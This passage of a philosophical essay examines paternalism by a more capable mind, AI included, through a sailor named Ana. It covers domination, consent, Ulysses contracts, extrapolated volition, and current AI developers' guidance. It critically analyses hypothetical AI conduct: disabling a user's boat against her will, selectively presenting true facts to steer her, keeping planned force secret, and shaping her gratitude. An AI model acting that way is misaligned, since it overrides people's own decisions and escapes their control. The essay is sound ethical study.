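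Ingham and Lovett propose that we can ignore a possible kind of interference if people would not behave significantly differently after learning that someone was not disposed to it. In a traditional patriarchal society, people who hear that a woman's husband is benevolent may treat her as more independent and offer her a job. In San Francisco, where people expect husbands not to interfere, the same news would make no difference. By this test, a more capable mind would dominate people while they were unsure of its intentions, because proof of its goodwill would change much of what they did. If they came to take its goodwill for granted, the proof would change nothing, and the domination would apparently end even though the mind had as much power as before. Critics object that this amounts to testing whether interference is sufficiently unlikely.

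Pettit accepts that people have reason to worry about the chance of interference, but he thinks being under someone's power gives them a separate reason to object, however small that chance is. The example of the kind master can't settle whether he is right, because real masters lose their tempers, fall into debt and die, leaving their slaves to somebody worse. Our sense that the kind master's slaves are unfree may partly reflect these dangers. If a mind's goodwill were practically certain, it would be much less obvious that its power over people was still objectionable. But if only the probability of interference matters, Ana would be completely free to sail whenever the mind was certain to allow it, even though the decision would still be the mind's. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has some reason to side with Pettit.

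In practice, nobody would know that the chance of interference was only 1 in 10,000, so someone who cared only about that chance could still want people to control the mind.

### Domination and inferiority

Niko Kolodny, whose criticisms Pettit's 2026 paper tries to answer, argues that the republican view implies that domination is everywhere. The people around Ana could stop her from sailing if they all joined together. If this possibility is enough for domination, countless potential groups dominate her, and any group strong enough to restrain them would dominate her too.

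Pettit replies that a group that has not formed has no power over anyone. Hostile customers in a café may dominate a newcomer if each knows the others would back them up, but Ana's neighbours have no such understanding. Critics find this reply rather ad hoc and think too many groups would still have dominating power. Even if Pettit is right about the neighbours, his reply does not show that the mind lacks dominating power, because the mind already exists and knows what it can do.

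Kolodny also thinks people's real complaint is about being inferior to another person, not being exposed to someone's will. In his view, only natural persons can stand in this relation, so a state or company cannot be anyone's superior, though the people who run it can.

It would then matter whether the mind is an enhanced human or an AI system. An enhanced human could be Ana's superior in Kolodny's sense, but an AI system presumably could not, so her complaint about an AI system would have to be against the people who owned or directed it. If nobody owned or directed it, she would have no complaint of this kind, however much power it had over her.

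As Pettit reads him, Kolodny also makes inferiority depend on how people use and regard their power. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband Torvald has power over her under the law and customs of the time. Pettit objects that, on Kolodny's view, Torvald's goodwill and regret about his power could end Nora's inferiority even if the law stayed the same. An enhanced human who disliked having power over Ana and never used it might likewise avoid making her an inferior, as long as she did not submit out of fear or gratitude. Kolodny's account therefore gives her a stronger complaint against someone who overrides her than against someone who merely could.

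Slaves and pets are both under someone's power and inferior in status, so these comparisons don't show whether power or status matters more. It may help to imagine an AI system with no owner that could control Ana's boat, her bank account and what she reads, in a society where nobody looks down on her. If the system's power over her still seems objectionable, that supports Pettit's account.

### Accepting a master for the benefits

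Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but doubts that this must be bad. An all-powerful and perfectly good god would dominate us too, yet many people, perhaps including some nonbelievers, would want one to exist. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity preparing to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A superintelligence that could stop the attack would be better than one that could never act against human interests. Luck concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons.

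The alien example is about preventing harm to others, which even Mill allowed. It might justify giving a mind the power to stop a massacre, but not the power to stop Ana for her own good.

Luck's comparison with parents is closer to her case. She cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children adequate care and intimacy without some power to dominate them. But Luck grants that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and she does not argue that adults are like children compared with a superintelligence. Even with children, it doesn't follow that the power itself is good. The encyclopedia entry on republicanism notes that laws giving children rights benefited them by limiting their parents' power, without destroying family life.

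A more capable mind could offer many benefits without having power over people's self-regarding choices. It could discover a cure that patients were free to refuse, or give Ana better storm warnings. If people withheld that power, they would lose only the benefits that come from overriding their choices. But it might be difficult to withhold only that power, because a mind able to stop a war could probably also stop Ana from sailing her yacht.

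### Non-domination as an interest

A welfarist can take account of domination by counting freedom from it as one of Ana's interests. Let D be what she loses by living under the mind's uncontrolled power, whether or not the mind ever uses it. D is separate from A, the autonomy she loses when the mind makes a decision for her.

If the mind is right nine times in ten, overriding people like Ana gains them 15 each on average, or 7 after subtracting an A of 8. If D is 50, and we ignore the further losses that build up over many overrides, the mind would have to make eight such overrides during Ana's life before she was better off on average for being under its power. She would be 43 worse off on average if it made only one, even though that override was expected to help her, and 50 worse off if it never interfered.

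The objection is therefore to the mind having the power, not to how the mind uses it. Once the mind has the power, Ana loses D whether or not it stops her, so D gives it no reason to let her sail. Instead, D gives the mind a reason to surrender its power and other people a reason not to grant it.

People whom the mind never overrides lose something too. Suppose D is only 5, and one person in ten makes a mistake so serious that an override would gain them 60. The average gain from overrides is 6, which is more than D, so a maximiser would give the mind its power. But nine people in ten would be 5 worse off, while the tenth would be 55 better off. Ana could not appeal to Rawls's objection to trading one person's losses for another's gains when only her interests were at stake, but she might be able to here if she was one of the nine.

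The size of D depends on the correct theory of well-being. Fear, flattery and the difficulty of making plans under someone else's power can make a life worse on any of the main theories, but people who rightly trusted the mind would suffer little from these. A hedonist might then conclude that being under its power did them no other harm. Pettit thinks that someone who discovered only later that another had held power over them would recognise that they had been in a bad position all along. His view fits best with an objective list theory on which independence is good in itself.

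A large enough benefit can outweigh D, whatever D's size. Suppose a mind with uncontrolled power would improve Ana's life by 500, or 450 after subtracting a D of 50. A mind that she and others could overrule might improve it by only 470, because people would sometimes stop it when it was right. A welfarist should prefer the mind that people can overrule. But if no such mind were available, the welfarist would have to recommend the one with uncontrolled power.

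Counting non-domination as an interest can even support giving the more capable mind power. Suppose Ana's employer, landlord and husband each dominate part of her life, each setting back her interests by 20. If the mind took control and restrained all three, its own domination would set her interests back by 50, which is less than the 60 she loses now. Republican theorists also want the state to protect people from one another's power, but they insist that citizens must control the state.

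The philosopher Rainer Forst has suggested treating non-domination as a side constraint. The mind then could not justify dominating Ana on the grounds that it had promised her 500 or would rescue her from three lesser masters. This protects her more firmly but, like Feinberg's view, requires giving up welfarism.

Equal consideration also covers the mind's own interests, if it has any. If people could alter an enhanced human or a conscious AI system at will, they would dominate it. Republicans think freedom has to be equal, so they would want laws that protect each side from the other. Such laws could stop people from interfering with the mind as they pleased and stop the mind from disabling Ana's boat. The mind would have little reason to object to that limit, since Ana has no right to disable other people's boats either.

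## Consent, delegation and what a person would want if better informed

Republicans object to power that the people under it can't control, so they have less reason to object if Ana gives the mind some power herself and can take it back. If she asked it to keep her in harbour whenever a gale was coming, it would be carrying out her own decision when it stopped her. But Ana has not agreed to anything just because she will be grateful later or would agree if she understood the risks, though defenders of paternalism often appeal to these claims.

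### Actual and advance consent

Actual consent is the most complete answer to the charge of paternalism. As Cholbi explains, if Ana agrees to what the mind does, it acts on her judgement and doesn't replace it with its own, though it may still think it judges better than she does. If she asks it to manage her savings, it works for her much as a stockbroker would, even if she never understands its trades.

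A person's consent to let a more capable mind act for her has to be at least minimally rational, and it covers only what she agreed to. If she lets the mind invest her savings, that doesn't allow it to freeze her account when she tries to buy a boat. Her consent also doesn't excuse other wrongs, such as misleading her to get it. If she can't withdraw it, she is under the mind's uncontrolled power from then on, much like Mill's voluntary slave.

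People can also hand over decisions without deciding to. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied people who treat language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. In about 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use grew between 2023 and 2026. The study also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 participants, who were often unaware that they used AI this way and unhappy about it when they saw the analysis. Asking for advice is not agreeing to follow it, but someone with this habit could end up letting a system make many of their decisions without having consented to that.

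Advance consent is more complicated because the person objects when the time comes. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, known as Ulysses contracts. While well, they agree to treatment they expect to refuse when ill. Cholbi thinks using force under such a contract is not paternalistic.

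Ulysses's earlier order has authority over his later one because he foresaw the change in himself, knew what would cause it, and told the crew which order to obey. Ana knows that she gets impatient in port, so she might similarly ask the mind to lock her engine if she tries to leave with a gale forecast. If she then shouts at it to unlock the engine, it can refuse on her own authority. Refusing is much harder to justify if she calmly points out that the gale has moved north, or needs the boat to rescue someone, because she is then responding to new information and not bewitched, as Ulysses was by the Sirens.

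Advance consent can fail whenever the contract doesn't distinguish losing one's judgement from changing one's mind. People may also bind themselves without knowing what their later lives will be like. A careful contract would state what triggers it, expire after a fixed time, and let someone other than the more capable mind release the person. If that mind both controlled the release and decided whether the person's judgement was sound, it could keep them bound indefinitely.

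Mr R., the paralysed rider who asked his doctors to disconnect his ventilator, differs from Ulysses in that he never asked anyone to ignore him if he later changed his mind. When he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, he was describing his values and perhaps predicting what he would want.

### Later approval

In his older essay on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin describes parents as wagering that their children will come to see that the restrictions on them were wise. He calls this "future-oriented consent". A more capable mind could make the same wager about adults and nearly always be right.

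However, Ana has not yet approved of anything when the mind disables her boat. If she thanks it twenty years later, that may be a reason to forgive it and some evidence that it was right about what was good for her. Her thanks don't show that it was entitled to act when it did.

Even as evidence, later approval is weaker than it looks, because people grow attached to the lives they have. Suppose Ana meets her husband in the year she would have sailed, and they have a child. At fifty she is glad that the mind stopped her, since she can't wish her child away. But if she had sailed, she might have been just as glad of that. If 90 per cent of would-be sailors are later pleased that the mind kept them ashore, and 88 per cent of those who sail are later pleased that they went, the 90 per cent is very little evidence that staying ashore was better for them. The comparison is also biased in favour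 of sailing, because it leaves out the sailors who drowned.

Later approval does least to justify an intervention when the intervention produced that approval. A mind that controlled what Ana read, or could alter her brain, could make her grateful for almost anything, so it could almost always pass a test of later approval. But it would be too strict to ignore every change of attitude that an intervention causes. A man whose family forces him to stop drinking may later approve because he is sober enough to see what drinking was doing to him.

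One possible test is whether the person would still approve after learning exactly how their approval came about. The sober man probably would, and Ana probably wouldn't if her gratitude came from a drug in her coffee. But a thorough enough drug could make her approve of having been drugged, so the more control a mind has over people's attitudes, the less their approval can justify what it does to them.

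### Correcting people by their own values

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger on the assumption that the stranger would agree. This hypothetical consent matters because the surgeon has to guess. Ana is awake and has refused, so nobody has to guess whether she consents. Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

What Ana would agree to may still matter to her autonomy. David Enoch distinguishes two things people value in autonomy: having the last word about their lives, and living in a way that fits their deepest commitments. If an informed Ana would choose to stay ashore, the mind might claim that keeping her there fits her commitments, but it couldn't claim that she had the last word.

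Ben-Moshe gives the fullest account of this kind of claim in his work on internal paternalism, which corrects people according to their own values rather than an outside standard. Those values may belong to a person's "true self", meaning their most deeply held, stable commitments, or to their "ideal self", meaning who they would be with a fuller imagination or more coherent values.

Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could accept the standard by thinking it through. Hitting her on the head with a hammer might change her mind, but it would not respect her ability to reason. He thinks paternalism is easiest to justify when the standard is the person's own and she could reach it by deliberation.

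In Mr R.'s case, this would mean leaving the ventilator connected for now and doing nothing to impair his ability to think about his decision. It would not justify keeping him alive indefinitely against his will. If he talks his situation through over a long period and still prefers to die, Ben-Moshe thinks his doctors should accept that this may be what he really wants. Insisting otherwise may be a mistake or "mere bluff".

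Evidence about a person's true self usually comes from the past, and Ana has spent years preparing for the voyage, which favours letting her go. Evidence about her ideal self might come from inconsistencies in what she wants now. Suppose she also says nothing matters more to her than seeing her niece grow up. The mind might then have internal grounds for holding the boat for a week to discuss with her how the two aims fit together. If she thought it over and still chose to go, it would no longer have those grounds. Keeping her ashore after that because long lives are better would be external paternalism, like giving blood to the Jehovah's Witness.

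Ben-Moshe suggests that internal paternalism can make people more autonomous, and might even count as soft paternalism, because it protects them from choices that are not fully their own. Nearly everyone's values conflict somewhere, so a more capable mind could stretch this idea to justify delaying almost any choice.

He warns that paternalists may project their own values onto someone's true self, and that a person may have no settled commitments on the matter. He would require doctors who practise this kind of paternalism to keep explaining their reasons to people who can hold them to account, and he leaves open whether the benefits of allowing such paternalism outweigh the risks. A more capable mind might know Mr R. better than any doctor could, but people would find it harder to check its account of who he really was.

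### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, proposed idealising people's wishes much further. His paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky later described this as an ideal to pursue only if an AI's makers were already very good at controlling its goals, not as a plan for a first attempt.

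In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his "volition" is for box B.

An AI that followed this proposal wouldn't necessarily be paternalistic. If people's extrapolated selves would want everyone to run their own lives, mistakes included, the AI would leave Ana alone. But her freedom would depend on a calculation she couldn't check.

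Yudkowsky measures the distance between a person's actual and extrapolated wishes by how hard it would be to explain the result to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to her, but only after a long education and a lot of argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. On Ben-Moshe's account, even a long-distance wish might come from the person's own values, but because she couldn't come to accept it by deliberation, acting on it would be almost as hard to justify as imposing a stranger's values.

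Small improvements can add up to a large change in a person. Ana might welcome becoming someone who understood storms better, that version of her might welcome a further improvement, and so on. The hundredth version might not care about the sea or any of Ana's friends. Ana's approval of the first change would not extend to the last, even if each version had approved of the next.

What Ana would want if she were better informed might also depend on the order in which she learned things. She might come to value safety if she read the memoirs of sailors' widows before those of the sailors, and adventure if she read them in the opposite order. If she would be equally well informed either way, neither preference would have a better claim to be what she really wanted, and a mind that chose the reading order would be choosing her preference for her.

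An ideal self can also be a poor guide because its situation differs from the actual person's. If Ana could imagine every day of the crossing perfectly, she might see no point in going, but the actual Ana wants to go partly to find out what it is like. The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by asking what the idealised person would want their actual self to want, given the actual self's circumstances. On this view the ideal Ana advises the real one, so Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss applies to the ideal Ana too.

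The idealised self's choices are therefore a weaker substitute for Ana's own consent the less able she is to follow the steps that lead to them. When she could follow the steps easily, the more capable mind can usually just tell her what she is missing. Hypothetical consent gives it a strong case for force mainly when there is no time to explain, as on Mill's damaged bridge, or when someone refuses to believe a plain fact, like Conly's man with the antifreeze. The case is weakest when the steps are far beyond her, which is also when a more capable mind would have the most to add.

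### Advice compared with override

Suppose the mind is right about the voyage. If it disables Ana's boat, she gains 20 but loses 8 in autonomy, so she is 12 better off. If it only advises her, and has a probability *q* of persuading her, she loses no autonomy and gains 20*q* on average. Advice is better if:

20*q* > 12, or *q* > 0.6

Advice would gain her 14 on average if the mind could persuade her seven times in ten. At three times in ten, advice would gain her only 6, and a maximiser would disable the boat.

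Advice does better still if the mind is fallible. If the mind is right nine times in ten, stopping people like Ana gains them an average of 15 each before counting autonomy and 7 after. Advice gains them 15*q*, so it is better once *q* is above about 0.47. This assumes that they are as likely to accept bad advice as good. If they are better at spotting bad advice, advice becomes the better option at a lower *q*.

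But the mind doesn't have to choose between the two. When its judgement is correct, it could advise Ana first and disable her boat only if she wasn't persuaded. On average, she would gain:

20*q* + 12(1 − *q*) = 12 + 8*q*

A maximiser would try advice first and use force if the advice failed, because this is better than relying on advice alone unless the advice is certain to work.

The calculation changes if Ana knows that the mind is holding force in reserve. She will then expect to stay ashore whatever she concludes, so she may lose the 8 even if she agrees with the advice. If she does, she gains only 12 however persuasive the mind is, and the mind would do better to renounce force whenever *q* is above 0.6. A maximiser might prefer to keep its plan secret, but people would find out if it disabled many boats. If autonomy is a side constraint, the mind must stop at advice even if it has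 only a one in ten chance of persuading her.

### When persuasion becomes control

The comparison also gives the mind a reason to become more persuasive, and it might not need to lie to do so. It could search through thousands of facts, predict how Ana would react to each, and tell her only those that would keep her ashore. If it could have sent her to sea just as easily with a different selection, the mind has in effect made the decision, even though Ana thought about it and everything she heard was true.

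One test of whether persuasion works through people's own judgement is whether it would have failed if the advice had been bad. Suppose a mind persuades people 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 30 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Their judgement still has a large effect on whether they agree. If it persuades them 90 per cent of the time either way, their agreement is no evidence that the advice is good, and the mind's influence is close to the power to disable their boats. If this kind of persuasion always worked and Ana also lost 8 in autonomy from it, she would be 12 better off, the same as if her boat were disabled.

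A patient often can't tell good medical advice from bad either, but can ask for a second opinion. A more capable mind could give Ana similar protection by presenting the best case for sailing as well, explaining how it had chosen what to tell her, and letting her consult an independent adviser. It would also have to give her time. Cholbi cites George Tsai's argument that someone can offer good reasons and still fail to respect a person's judgement, for instance by giving her too many at once while pressing for a quick decision. Cholbi thinks bribing people for their own good can be paternalistic too. If the mind offered Ana money to stay at home, the money would be a reason unrelated to whether the voyage was a good idea.

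Even ordinary advice can change what people do without improving their understanding much. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) ran a randomised trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversations altered how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. A change in someone's behaviour after talking to an AI is therefore poor evidence that they understand the issue better. The result is not evidence of manipulation, though, since people follow sensible advice from accountants in the same way.

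Very persuasive minds also pose a problem for Ben-Moshe's test. A mind that could argue almost anyone into almost anything could truthfully claim that Ana would come to accept its standard after deliberation, so the test protects her only if the deliberation must be her own.

### What AI developers tell their systems to do

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act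 for themselves.

A model that understands what people value could easily start acting on what they would want if better informed. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user may come to regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user think again. But even if it expects the user to decide against sending the email, it should not act as though the user had already decided. This rules out treating predicted consent as actual consent, even when the prediction is correct.

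The Spec is less clear about how hard a model may push. It allows the model to raise such considerations "when appropriate", and a very persuasive model could change many decisions by doing so. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), commits the company not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these principles are unchanged. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

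Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, writes that most of the rules in OpenAI's new Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. That description leaves open how far the limits may protect users from themselves. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the Spec, but it writes the Spec and sets the limits itself. It also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

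In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term flourishing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Claude could therefore tell Ana that it was worried about her voyage and still help her plan the route. But this guidance makes autonomy one consideration to be weighed, and the word "generally" allows exceptions that Anthropic does not list.

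Anthropic also tells Claude that something has probably gone wrong if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This test would catch a model that hid its selection of facts from Ana to avoid her objections, but it might miss one that would have been comfortable telling her everything because it was so sure it was helping her.

*Positive Alignment*, the May 2026 paper on AI for human flourishing, goes further than either company in letting a system resist a user's immediate requests if the user has authorised it to. Its authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call this "consented guidance". They contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces the user's goals. Some people might choose a system that just follows instructions, and others might choose one that holds them to their long-term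 aims.

This is close to a Ulysses contract, and it raises the same problem of what the system should do when the user changes their mind. If Ana can cancel the arrangement whenever she likes, it won't hold her when she is most tempted to leave in a gale. If she can't, the system has to decide whether she is being reckless or has good reason to go. The paper also proposes letting communities, as well as individuals, choose what a system aims at. If Ana's town chose a system that kept its sailors ashore, she could be bound by that choice without having consented to it herself.
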